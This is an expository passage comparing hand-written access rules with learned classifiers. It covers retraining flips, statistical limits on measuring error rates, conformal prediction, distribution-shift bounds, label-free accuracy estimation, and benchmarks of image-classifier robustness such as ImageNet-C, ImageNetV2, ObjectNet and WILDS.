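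Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) also complained in *CYC* that large programs were brittle when given problems their builders hadn't foreseen. As a remedy, they planned to spend the following decade writing down a huge store of facts and common sense, so that a program could use general knowledge, or reason by analogy, when its specialized rules didn't cover a problem. They had considered machine learning, but decades of work had convinced them that it would struggle to scale up without a large base of knowledge about the world.

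Hand-written knowledge was expensive, as Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, showed with the example of R1, later called XCON. Digital Equipment Corporation used it to check that customers' computer orders were complete and to work out how the parts fitted together. The program grew from about 700 rules to about 3,500 and took more than 50 person-years of work after the first prototype. The group that monitored it sorted problem reports into five kinds:

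- a wrong description of a component in the database
- a wrong rule
- a missing rule
- wrong input
- confusion on the part of the person reporting the problem

Apart from the last, an administrator of access rules would recognize all of these.

XCON also needed new rules because its job changed. Of about 2,500 added rules, roughly half refined what the program already did, another 35% dealt with new types of computer, and about 15% extended the program to tasks such as laying out cables. Even a flawless first version would have needed the rules for new computers and new tasks. Maintenance remained costly, but Bobrow and colleagues considered it well worth the money because XCON by then configured more than 97% of the orders for one family of machines.

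John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought that programs should learn their own rules. *Much coming from little*, by the economist Arrow, contrasts this approach with expert systems, whose builders question experts to codify what they know. Holland instead let the program learn from experience. In the 1986 book *Induction*, quoted in Bull and Kovacs's *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, Holland and his co-authors wrote that their systems could perform and learn without the "brittleness" of most expert systems.

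Forrest and Mitchell (2016) describe Holland's "learning classifier system" as a program with a population of if-then rules that compete to act. Despite its name, it worked quite differently from a neural network. The program generates new rules by trial and error, strengthens those whose predictions lead to rewards and weakens the rest. Over time it builds up general rules for common cases and more specific ones for exceptions.

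This design was also meant to let a program learn new things without losing old ones. Holland argued that stronger, better-tested rules would win the competition in "well-practiced situations", so new rules would matter only in unfamiliar ones. A neural network has no separate rules to protect in this way, because the same weights help determine its answers to both familiar and unfamiliar requests.

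### Rules and classifiers compared

The table sets the failures of access rules beside those of learned classifiers.

| | Access-control rule | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of error | A person misstated the policy, missed a case, relied on bad data or made a programming mistake | The classes overlap, or the training examples left the boundary uncertain |
| Where errors lie | In every request that meets the faulty condition or takes the unchecked path | Near the decision boundary, and in regions with few or no examples |
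| Can anyone list them? | Often, once somebody has found the fault | Only the ones that tests have turned up |
| Repair | Correct the rule, the data or the code | Move the threshold, add features or retrain |
| What an attacker gains from finding one | Reliable access wherever the same fault exists, until somebody fixes it | An input that works against this model, and perhaps others like it, possibly even after retraining |

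The intern can read the payroll because the rule admits the whole finance department. Once Omar notices, he can list everyone else with the same unwanted access by running one query on the personnel database. If he notices that the classifier has admitted Lena, he still doesn't know who else it admits. He can work that out here only because the example has two features and three weights. To do the same for Nobi and colleagues' network, he would have to run it on every user and every file, then compare the answers with a policy that nobody may have written down.

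### Patching and retraining

Engineers can try to correct the classifier by adding Lena's request to the training data with the label "deny" and training it again. The original classifier computed *z* = −2 + 1.5*s* + 0.5*r*, where *s* marks a matching department and *r* counts the finance files opened last month. Suppose that retraining produces

*z* = −2.5 + 1.5*s* + 0.4*r*.

Lena opened five finance files and works in another department, so her *z* falls from 0.5 to −0.5 and her score from 0.62 to 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier now correctly refuses her. But Priya, who opened two files and in this version still works in finance, has a *z* of −0.2 and a score of 0.45. She can no longer read a file she is supposed to read, and neither can anyone else in finance who opened exactly two files.

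With other weights, the model would have refused Lena and still admitted Priya. But training only lowers the average penalty, and *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that this doesn't constrain what an updated model does with any particular input.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a case like Priya's a negative flip: the old model classified the input correctly and the new one does not. A positive flip is the reverse. The overall error rate reveals only the difference between them:

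new error rate = old error rate − positive flips + negative flips.

Suppose a classifier gets 500 of 10,000 test requests wrong. Retraining corrects 300 of those but breaks 200 that were right before. The error rate falls from 5% to 4%, but employees who had learned to work around the old mistakes may find the new version worse.

Yan and colleagues propose reducing negative flips by changing how the new model is trained. Distillation trains a new model partly to imitate an old one, but plain distillation also copies the old model's mistakes. Their version, focal distillation, gives more weight to the examples the old model classified correctly. They also found that using an ensemble of networks as the old model reduced negative flips further without making the new model less accurate. These methods make negative flips rarer but don't guarantee that Priya keeps her access.

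*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* later described a related security problem, which it calls a robustness negative flip. An updated model can still classify an ordinary input correctly but lose the old model's resistance to deliberate changes to that input. A company could therefore retrain a classifier to stop one attack and make it vulnerable to another that used to fail. Researchers were still working on ordinary negative flips five years after Yan and colleagues' paper, for instance in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025).

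Editing rules can also cause failures that seem much like a classifier's negative flips. At Tymshare, the rule for when a program could open a file eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy recalls that every added permission created security problems in programs that had been secure, and every added restriction broke legitimate programs.

An administrator can check what an edit will do before making it. When she deletes Priya's line from the access list, one person's access to one file changes. When she adds "and has worked here for three months" to the department rule, the only people who lose access are those who met the old condition but don't meet the new one, and she can list them from the personnel database. Hardy's fourteen operators made this harder, because the effects depended on how many different programs used the rules. With a retrained network, engineers can compare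 the old and new answers on whatever requests they have collected, but they can't tell in advance from the weights which other requests will get a different answer.

### Software flaws nobody knows about

Hand-written software also contains many errors that nobody has found, so the comparison may seem too generous to it. OWASP counted about 175,000 records of publicly known vulnerabilities that it could match to a type of weakness, up from 125,000 in 2021. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab spent two months auditing PHP's source code, but a limited budget restricted the audit to the most critical components, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results*. Website owners could not have listed the PHP2Shell flaws before somebody discovered them.

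Measuring errors in ordinary use can miss flaws that an attacker could exploit. A server with the PHP2Shell flaws could have answered every normal request correctly for years, with a measured error rate of zero, while still letting in any attacker who knew about them. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found biometric systems that made few errors on real people but accepted many random inputs.

Large hand-written programs contain many errors, mostly unknown until somebody finds them, and in this respect they differ from classifiers only in degree. Small, separate checks differ much more clearly. No general method can determine what every possible program will do, but an access list is very simple. An administrator can read every line of a list with 40 names and know what answer it gives for each person, as long as the software that enforces it is sound. This is why Anderson wanted the reference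 monitor to be small enough to examine completely.

The objection is also weaker against the claim that rules and classifiers differ in how they can be repaired. When engineers find a flaw in code, they can usually identify the instructions responsible, explain why they give the wrong result and correct them for all inputs at once. Hardy's compiler is a harder case, since no single line caused the flaw and the lasting solution was a different design. Even so, Hardy could state exactly how the system had gone wrong, which was by using the compiler's permission for a request that should have depended on the user's. The only comparable explanation for Lena's access to the payroll is that the classifier's score, five times 0.5 minus 2, was above zero.

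## Why is a classifier's error rate hard to bound?

Omar can't list everyone the classifier wrongly admits to the payroll, but he can estimate how often it makes mistakes. He randomly picks 10,000 of the requests the company receives, works out the right answer to each, and counts how many the classifier gets wrong.

### What a test set establishes

Suppose it gets 100 wrong, or 1%. Another 10,000 requests would have given a slightly different count, so the true error rate over all the company's requests is probably not exactly 1%. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far apart the two are likely to be. If *p* is the true error rate, *p̂* the rate in the test and *n* the number of independent test cases, then

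P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2*n*), which is 0.0136 for 10,000 cases. The true error rate is therefore within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured one, with 95% confidence. This holds for any classifier and doesn't require looking inside the network.

Making the margin of error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many tests. Hoeffding's inequality requires more tests than necessary when errors are rare, because it also has to cover classifiers that are wrong half the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives an approximate formula that uses the expected error rate. At 95% confidence, estimating a small rate *p* to within *d* takes about (1.96/*d*)² × *p* tests. Estimating a rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,600 tests, and estimating a rate of one in a million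 to within half that rate takes about 15 million.

The bound is simpler to calculate if the classifier makes no mistakes in testing. A classifier with error rate *p* gets through *n* independent tests without a mistake with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* tests without a mistake, the error rate is therefore below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Ten thousand such tests bound the error rate at 0.03%, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million. A single mistake among those three million would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

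These tests bound the rate of false accepts only if every one is an illegitimate request. The company with a million requests a day receives only 100 illegitimate ones, so it would need 82 years to collect three million, even if it could identify them all.

### Very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 worked out what this means for computers that control aircraft and nuclear plants. Both were about hand-written software.

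Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft fail catastrophically less than once in 10⁹ hours. They imagine an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

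*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

The program therefore has an even chance of running for as long as it already has. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion more hours must first watch it run for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. An observer who can test for only a thousand hours would essentially have to expect a million hours before testing in order to expect a million afterward.

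Butler and Finelli reach much the same conclusion by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight averages 10¹⁰ hours between failures. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait about 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

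Fixing faults as they appear still leaves the error rate hard to bound. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones cause failures less and less often. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, about twelve times as much testing made the average time to failure less than four times as long. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Any repair may also introduce a new fault, so a long record without failures before the repair is weak evidence that the program is reliable after it. Retraining a classifier raises the same difficulty, since it can introduce errors on inputs the classifier used to get right.

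Systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to expect a failure even if it met the aircraft standard. Fast testing may help less with a classifier. It can process recorded requests far faster than people make them, but testers also have to determine whether each answer is correct, which can take much longer than running the program.

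Computers have since become much cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests. They say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test oracle, the procedure that decides if an answer was right, is trustworthy. For access requests, the oracle may be Omar. Judging three million requests at one a minute would take him about 25 years of full-time work. If he misjudged one in a thousand, even a perfect classifier would appear to have an error rate of 0.1%.

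The lowest failure probability that anyone can justify claiming depends on the system and on what evidence there is about it besides tests. Littlewood and Strigini say they never proposed a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, though people sometimes cite their 1993 paper for one. For a short access list, the other evidence includes a complete reading of the list, whereas the case for trusting a network depends much more heavily on tests.

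### Averages, groups and related cases

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the average error rate across all requests. An average of 1% could mean 20% on one twentieth of the requests, perhaps those from contractors or staff who work at night, and zero on the rest.

Omar could measure the error rate for contractors separately, but only 500 of his 10,000 test cases would come from them, which widens the margin of error to 6 points. For a group with 20 test cases, the margin is 30 points. He also has to think of a group before he can measure its error rate, and the personnel database has no category for people like Lena, who open finance files for reasons unrelated to payroll.

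Because errors are uneven, the average error rate also depends on what each user asks. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that an error rate means little without an "operational profile", a statement of which tasks occur in use and how often. In one evaluation he cites, the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. It would answer about 87% of questions correctly for a user whose questions were nine-tenths of the first kind, and about 59% for a user with the reverse mix.

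The test cases also have to be independent. Suppose Omar's 10,000 requests came from 200 employees with 50 requests each, and the classifier was either right about all of a person's requests or wrong about all of them. He would effectively have 200 cases, and the margin would be nearly 10 points instead of 1.4. The classifier also has to be final before the test. If engineers try 100 versions on the same 10,000 requests and keep the best, the margin that covers all 100 versions is 2 points. If they then adjust that version in response to its mistakes, they need new test cases.

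The company could require two classifiers to agree before granting a request, but it couldn't calculate their combined false accept rate by multiplying their individual rates unless they failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written programs don't fail independently because some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, the other is more likely than usual to fail on it too. Suppose each classifier accepts 1% of illegitimate requests. If they failed independently, both would accept the same illegitimate request only 0.01% of the time. But if all the false accepts come from a hard 5% of the illegitimate requests, and each classifier accepts a fifth of those, then both accept 0.2% of all illegitimate requests, or 20 times as many, even if their mistakes are independent within that 5%.

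### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantees that the set contains the right answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 99%.

To set it up, engineers hold back some labelled requests, say 999. For each, they compute one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer, so a high number means the classifier did badly. They sort the numbers and take the 990th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8. For a new request, the system keeps every answer to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.2, which is one minus 0.8. Priya's request got 0.62 for "grant", which leaves 0.38 for "deny", so the system keeps both answers and could pass her request to a person. For a request that got 0.95 for "grant", the system would keep only "grant".

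The guarantee assumes that the new request and the 999 examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. The new request's number is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 99% probability of falling among the lowest 990. This holds for any classifier, even a badly calibrated one, and for a small number of examples. Independent requests from an unchanging source are exchangeable. After a merger, the new requests differ systematically from the old ones, and the argument no longer applies. Barber and colleagues extended the method in 2023 to data that are not exchangeable, but the guarantee weakens as the new data differ more from the old.

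Like the error rate in a test, the 99% is an average, so the set may still miss the right answer for a fifth of contractors. The average can also hide a higher error rate among definite answers. If the system returns both answers for 90% of requests, those sets can't be wrong. All the mistakes, up to 1% of the total, then fall among the other 10%, so as many as one definite answer in ten may be wrong. A poor classifier can keep the guarantee by returning both answers more often, so conformal prediction doesn't directly show how well the underlying model performs, as Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues note in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026).

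Engineers can get a separate guarantee for illegitimate requests by calibrating on those alone. They need at least 99 examples to limit the error rate to 1%, and at least 999,999 to limit it to one in a million, which would take 27 years to collect at 100 a day.

### Repeated and deliberate attempts

Someone whom the classifier refuses can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

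1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a false accept rate of 1%, ten attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one false accept, and 69 attempts give an even chance. Locking an account after a few refusals helps because it limits the number of attempts.

Real attempts usually aren't independent. A deterministic classifier that refuses a request will refuse the identical request every time, so an intruder has to change something before trying again. The chance of success can also vary between intruders. Suppose the 1% error rate arises because 5% of intruders get in on a fifth of their attempts and the rest never do. After ten attempts, only about 4.5% of all intruders have succeeded, fewer than the formula gives, but each intruder in that 5% has had a nearly 90% chance of getting in.

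The formula also models the intruder as trying things at random, but one who knows how the classifier works can do much better. In the small payroll classifier, anyone outside finance gets in by opening five finance files in a month. If one marketing employee in a thousand happens to do that, a test on ordinary requests will measure a false accept rate of 0.1% for marketing. A marketing employee who has worked out the rule can open five files on purpose and get in every time. The 0.1% correctly measures how often employees meet the rule by chance, but it doesn't predict how often someone who is trying to meet it will succeed.

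Zhao says that a claim about reliability doesn't replace a separate argument about security. The distinction applies to hand-written software too, including servers with the PHP2Shell flaws, which ordinary requests might never have triggered. To defend against an attacker, the owner needs to know whether a harmful input exists and how hard it is to find. A proof that covered every possible input could show whether one exists, but a random sample of requests can't, however large.

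### A bound for new conditions

Even without an opponent, the requests may change. In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound on a classifier's error under new conditions. Call the old source of requests *S* and the new one *T*, and let *h* be a classifier from some family *H*, such as all networks of a certain design. Then

error_*T*(*h*) ≤ error_*S*(*h*) + ½ *d*(*S*, *T*) + λ.

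The first term on the right, error_*S*(*h*), is the error rate under the old conditions, which Omar measured with his 10,000 requests.

The second term, ½ *d*(*S*, *T*), measures how much the new requests differ from the old ones, based on how often classifiers in the family *H* disagree with each other. Any two classifiers in *H* disagree at some rate on the old requests and at some rate on the new ones. The term is the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs, so it is zero if every pair disagrees equally often on both sources. Estimating it takes requests from both sources but no labels, because we can check whether two classifiers disagree without knowing the right answer.

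The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that any single classifier in the family could achieve on the two sources together:

λ = min over *h′* in *H* of [error_*S*(*h′*) + error_*T*(*h′*)].

λ is small if some classifier does well under both the old and the new conditions. Estimating λ requires labels from the new conditions, because λ depends on the correct answers there.

Suppose the new management changes who may read what after the merger, so the right answer changes for 30% of requests, while the requests themselves look exactly as before. The second term is then zero. But any classifier gives the same answer to each of the affected requests before and after the change, so it must be wrong one of the two times, and λ is at least 0.3. Omar's first two terms would still add up to only 1%. An access list also gives wrong answers if nobody updates it, but an administrator can compare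 it with the new policy line by line.

The bound is often too loose to be useful even when λ is small. A large family of networks usually contains a pair that agree on nearly all the old requests and disagree on nearly all the new ones. The second term is then close to 1 and the bound allows an error rate of 100%, though the actual error may be far lower.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

Since bounds are loose and labels are expensive, researchers have tried to predict a classifier's accuracy on new data from the unlabelled data alone.

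One method, importance weighting, reuses the old labels to estimate the error rate on a new mix of requests. Suppose the classifier gets 1% of requests from finance wrong and 6% of those from marketing. If finance used to send 90% of the requests and now sends half, with marketing sending the rest, reweighting the old results raises the estimated error rate from 1.5% to 3.5%. The estimate is correct as long as the error rate within each department stays the same.

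Other methods estimate accuracy from the classifier's confidence. Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, starts with labelled examples from the old conditions. If the classifier got 92% of those examples right, ATC picks the confidence level that 92% of the classifier's answers exceeded, perhaps 0.7. If only 80% of the classifier's answers to the new requests exceed 0.7, ATC predicts 80% accuracy. Agreement methods instead compare several separately trained models and treat more frequent agreement as a sign of higher accuracy.

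*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It measured how well each method ranked the models by accuracy, using a rank correlation where 1 means a perfect order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the exact reverse. It counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7. The table shows six of the datasets.

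| Dataset | What differs from the training data | Effective methods, out of 10 | ATC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption, such as noise | 9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 9 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| iWildCam | Locations of wildlife cameras | 0 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs chosen because a classifier had got them wrong | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| CelebA | Blond men, who were rare in training | 0 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
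| CheXpert | Chest X-rays of women who are ill | 1 | 0.05 | −0.53 |

These methods do well on artificial corruption, where researchers had mostly tested them, but fail on many natural changes. On the chest X-rays, the agreement method tended to rank worse models above better ones.

Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence causes the failures on particular groups. Classifiers trained mostly on blond women and dark-haired men label blond men as "not blond" with high confidence, and a method that relies on confidence counts these mistakes as correct. In their tests, most methods worked well on ordinary categories of picture that had no such misleading association. The ImageNet-A result is worrying for security because an attacker also selects inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

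A correct ranking doesn't show how large the error is. The best method in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the classifier's predictions with those of CLIP, a general-purpose model of images and text, and uses the mixture in place of the missing labels. Over 18 test sets, its estimates were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 for the next best method. That may be accurate enough for choosing between two models, but it is little help to an owner who wants to know whether the error rate is 1% or 5%.

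The errors also vary widely between datasets, which the average doesn't show. In *ALSA* (2025), one version of the method was off by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10.2, a newer set of the same kinds of pictures as the training data, but by 5.1 points on artificially corrupted pictures. ATC was off by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10.2 and 2.3 on the corrupted pictures. An owner without labels cannot check whether the error on their own data is small or large.

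More careful calibration improves estimates of a classifier's error. MOVAL, a tool Li and colleagues developed, adjusts confidence separately for each class, because classifiers tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. In tests on six tasks with 6,572 settings, it reduced estimation error on real-world classification by 43% compared with earlier methods. It is mainly for changes in how data were acquired, such as a different scanner.

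*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the usual assumption behind such methods, that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input does not. The merger with the new access policy violates this assumption because it changes the right answer for some requests. The requests and the classifier's scores stay the same, so any method that uses only those will predict the same accuracy as before. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of how organisations monitor models in use, describes the opposite problem, in which methods that compare distributions can raise an alarm over a change that doesn't affect accuracy.

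Research on language models has produced mixed results too. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the rate at which a model repeated the same answer tracked its accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset. But *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) found financial questions that models consistently got wrong, some with complete agreement. No method based only on agreement can detect the errors on which models agree completely. A second model may help. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses the probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer, and low probability predicted mistakes better than the first model's own uncertainty did.

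Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, attempted the harder task of predicting a loss of accuracy under new conditions from training records alone. He trained small networks on handwritten digits with a coloured pixel that gave away the answer, and removed the pixel for the test. A simple predictor then predicted whether a lasting loss of accuracy would appear within the next 200 training steps. It was right 74% of the time for the type of network it had learned from and 58% for another type, compared with 50% for guessing.

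### Collecting new labels

A modest number of human labels from the new conditions can replace much of this guesswork. Prediction-powered inference, which *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes, combines these labels with cheap automatic judgements. Suppose an automatic judge estimates an error rate of 4% on 100,000 new requests. People then check 500 of these, chosen at random, and find an error rate of 5%, while the judge's estimate for the same 500 was 3%. Adding the 2-point difference to the original 4% gives a corrected estimate of 6%.

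The labeled sample has to be random, and labels collected in the course of normal work usually aren't. Hospitals learn a patient's test result only if a doctor ordered the test. In experiments with hospital records, *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) found that methods which corrected only for this selective testing, or only for differences between hospitals, could give wrong estimates of how well a model would do in a new hospital. A company that relies on complaints has a similar problem, because it hears about false rejects but not about false accepts.

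A random audit would correct that imbalance, but measuring false accepts this way would require checking a very large number of requests. Only one request in 10,000 is illegitimate, so an auditor would have to check about three million to find 300 illegitimate ones, enough to support a claimed false-accept rate of 1%. The security team could instead send 300 forged requests of its own, but this would only measure how often the classifier accepts the team's forgeries, which may be easier to spot than a thief's.

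## How much accuracy is lost when the inputs change?

Before a classifier is used in new conditions, its owner has no labeled examples from those conditions to test it on. The best available guide is how much accuracy similar classifiers have lost in experiments. Most of these experiments use pictures, because researchers can alter a photograph, or take another one of the same kind of object, without changing the right answer.

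### Four kinds of shift

Let *x* be an input, such as a request or a photograph, and *y* its correct label. The probability of meeting a particular pair can be written in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) · P(*x* | *y*).

Researchers classify shifts by which of these factors changes.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), changes, but the right answer for each input doesn't. If the company replaces the camera at its front door, every photograph may come out darker, but the same people should still get in.

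In a label shift, the class frequencies P(*y*) change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Suppose thieves steal a batch of passwords, and illegitimate requests rise from 100 to 10,000 a day, out of a million requests in total. A classifier that gets 1% of each class wrong will still do so, but it will let in 100 illegitimate requests a day instead of one. Half of its refusals will be correct, up from about one in a hundred.

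In a concept shift, P(*y* | *x*) changes, so the same input has a new right answer, such as when new management changes who may read what after a merger.

In a subpopulation shift, the mix of groups changes. For example, a classifier might have a 1% error rate, with all of its errors on requests from contractors, who send 5% of requests. If contractors start sending half of all requests, the error rate rises to 10%, even though no request has become harder to classify.

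Real changes often combine these. A new hospital may have different scanners, different patients and more cases of a disease.

### Three new tests for ImageNet classifiers

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on ImageNet for almost ten years. Three papers that year tested whether the classifiers' high scores would carry over to other pictures.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, altered ImageNet's own test pictures. Their ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity each. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they compare each classifier with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. For a corruption *c*, they add up the classifier's error rates *E* over the five severities *s* and divide by AlexNet's total:

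CE(*c*) = Σₛ *E*(*s*, *c*) / Σₛ *E*_AlexNet(*s*, *c*).

The average over all 15 corruptions was 76.7% for ResNet-50, a popular later network, so it made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet. But ResNet-50 made far fewer errors on clean pictures too, 23.9% against 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore calculated a second measure that subtracts each network's clean error rate first, so that it compares only the increase in errors. On that measure ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet.

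Both results can be true. Suppose corruption raises an old network's error rate from 40% to 80% and a new one's from 24% to 64%. The new network makes a fifth fewer errors on corrupted pictures, but both error rates rise by 40 percentage points. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness, in the sense of how much the error rate rises, had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet. Some larger networks did better, and ResNeXt-101 scored 80.1% on the second measure.

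They also made short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from one frame to the next. When the change was in scale, a ResNet-18 gave different answers on consecutive frames 15.6% of the time.

ImageNet-C may overstate the loss of accuracy for some uses. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey, quotes the objection that the benchmark assumes no advance information about the corruption is available, even if the same corruption occurs repeatedly. A camera in fog records thousands of foggy pictures in a row, and engineers could use them to adjust the classifier.

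The second test used new, uncorrupted pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 of them by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from Flickr, the same source, and from a similar period, and hired workers on the same platform to check the labels. Accuracy on this new set, ImageNetV2, was still 11 to 14 points lower than on the original. One of the best networks fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%.

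Chance could explain only about one point of this with 10,000 pictures. Another suspect was the repeated use of the old test set, since researchers had spent years choosing designs that scored well on it. In that case, the newest designs should have lost the most. They lost slightly less, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. A straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

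Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures they had collected, the networks returned to almost exactly their original accuracy. A detail of how people selected the pictures therefore changed accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

The third test, *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019), consists of 50,000 pictures that people took of objects in their own homes. They followed randomly chosen instructions on how to turn the object, what background to put it against and where to hold the camera. Chairs in ImageNet usually stand upright in a room, whereas one in ObjectNet might lie on its side on a bed. The pictures cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those shared classes, accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

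Part of this loss arose because many of the pictures show several objects, while the classifier has to name one, as Borji (2020) pointed out in *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet*. He drew a box around the right object in 18,574 pictures and ran six networks on the boxed areas alone. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. Across all objects, cropping to the boxes recovered about 10 to 15 points of the published loss. With his own code, cropping improved accuracy by 20 to 30 points, but even if the published results improved by 30, a gap of at least 15 points would remain. Borji also found wrong labels and objects that people would struggle to name, although people had scored around 95% in a pilot study by Barbu and colleagues.

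### Shifts in real use

Classifiers used in hospitals or nature reserves will face different changes from these. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in several fields to assemble ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. One task is to find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. Another is to identify animals photographed by cameras in new places, and a third is to label online comments as toxic or not, regardless of which demographic group they mention.

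On all ten tasks, models trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse under the new conditions than under the old ones. Training methods designed to cope with shifts did not close the gap. In the satellite task, a network that identified land use was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, although its training data included both regions.

We can't tell from these results how often a real shift reduces accuracy, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets where accuracy fell sharply. They also describe five realistic shifts that caused no appreciable loss, including changes of location when recognizing objects from cars and new users when judging whether Yelp reviews were favourable.

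### Newer models on these tests

Models trained on very large collections of captioned pictures have since recovered much of the lost accuracy. In 2022, Google's CoCa scored 86.3% on ImageNet, 80.7% on ImageNetV2 and 82.7% on ObjectNet, without further training on ImageNet's examples. The gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet had shrunk from more than 40 points to less than four.

However, the improvement depends on the kind of change. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) compared 38 models, including versions of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. The CLIP models did almost as well on CO3D, another collection of everyday objects, as on ImageNet, but they lost accuracy on objects in unusual poses. Models that did better on ImageNet were less affected by pose. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View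 Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested newer models on picking out objects in a scene after seeing it from other angles. DINOv3 was among the best, but performance typically declined as the camera moved further from those angles.

Accuracy also depends on the size of the change. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Robustness May Be More Brittle than We Think* that a network that copes with one degree of shift may not cope with another, and that CLIP could be sensitive to very small shifts on tasks that were new to it.

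Training against one threat can also make a model worse at handling another. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models, which process both pictures and text. SigLIP2, a newer model than CLIP, did best in nearly all the conditions. One test used ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that older networks had misclassified but that people get right about 90% of the time. The versions of CLIP trained to resist deliberate changes to pixels scored only 34% on it, lower than ordinary CLIP, so an owner who chose one because it was called "robust" would have got the wrong model for this kind of change.

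### Accuracy on the line

The networks in Recht and colleagues' experiment kept almost the same ranking on the new pictures. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues examined whether this holds more widely. They evaluated more than 3,000 trained models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, on several tasks and shifts, and plotted each model's accuracy in new conditions against its accuracy in familiar ones.

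They stretched both axes with the inverse of the normal distribution, Φ⁻¹, which turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. On this scale the points for many shifts lay close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ *a* · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + *b*.

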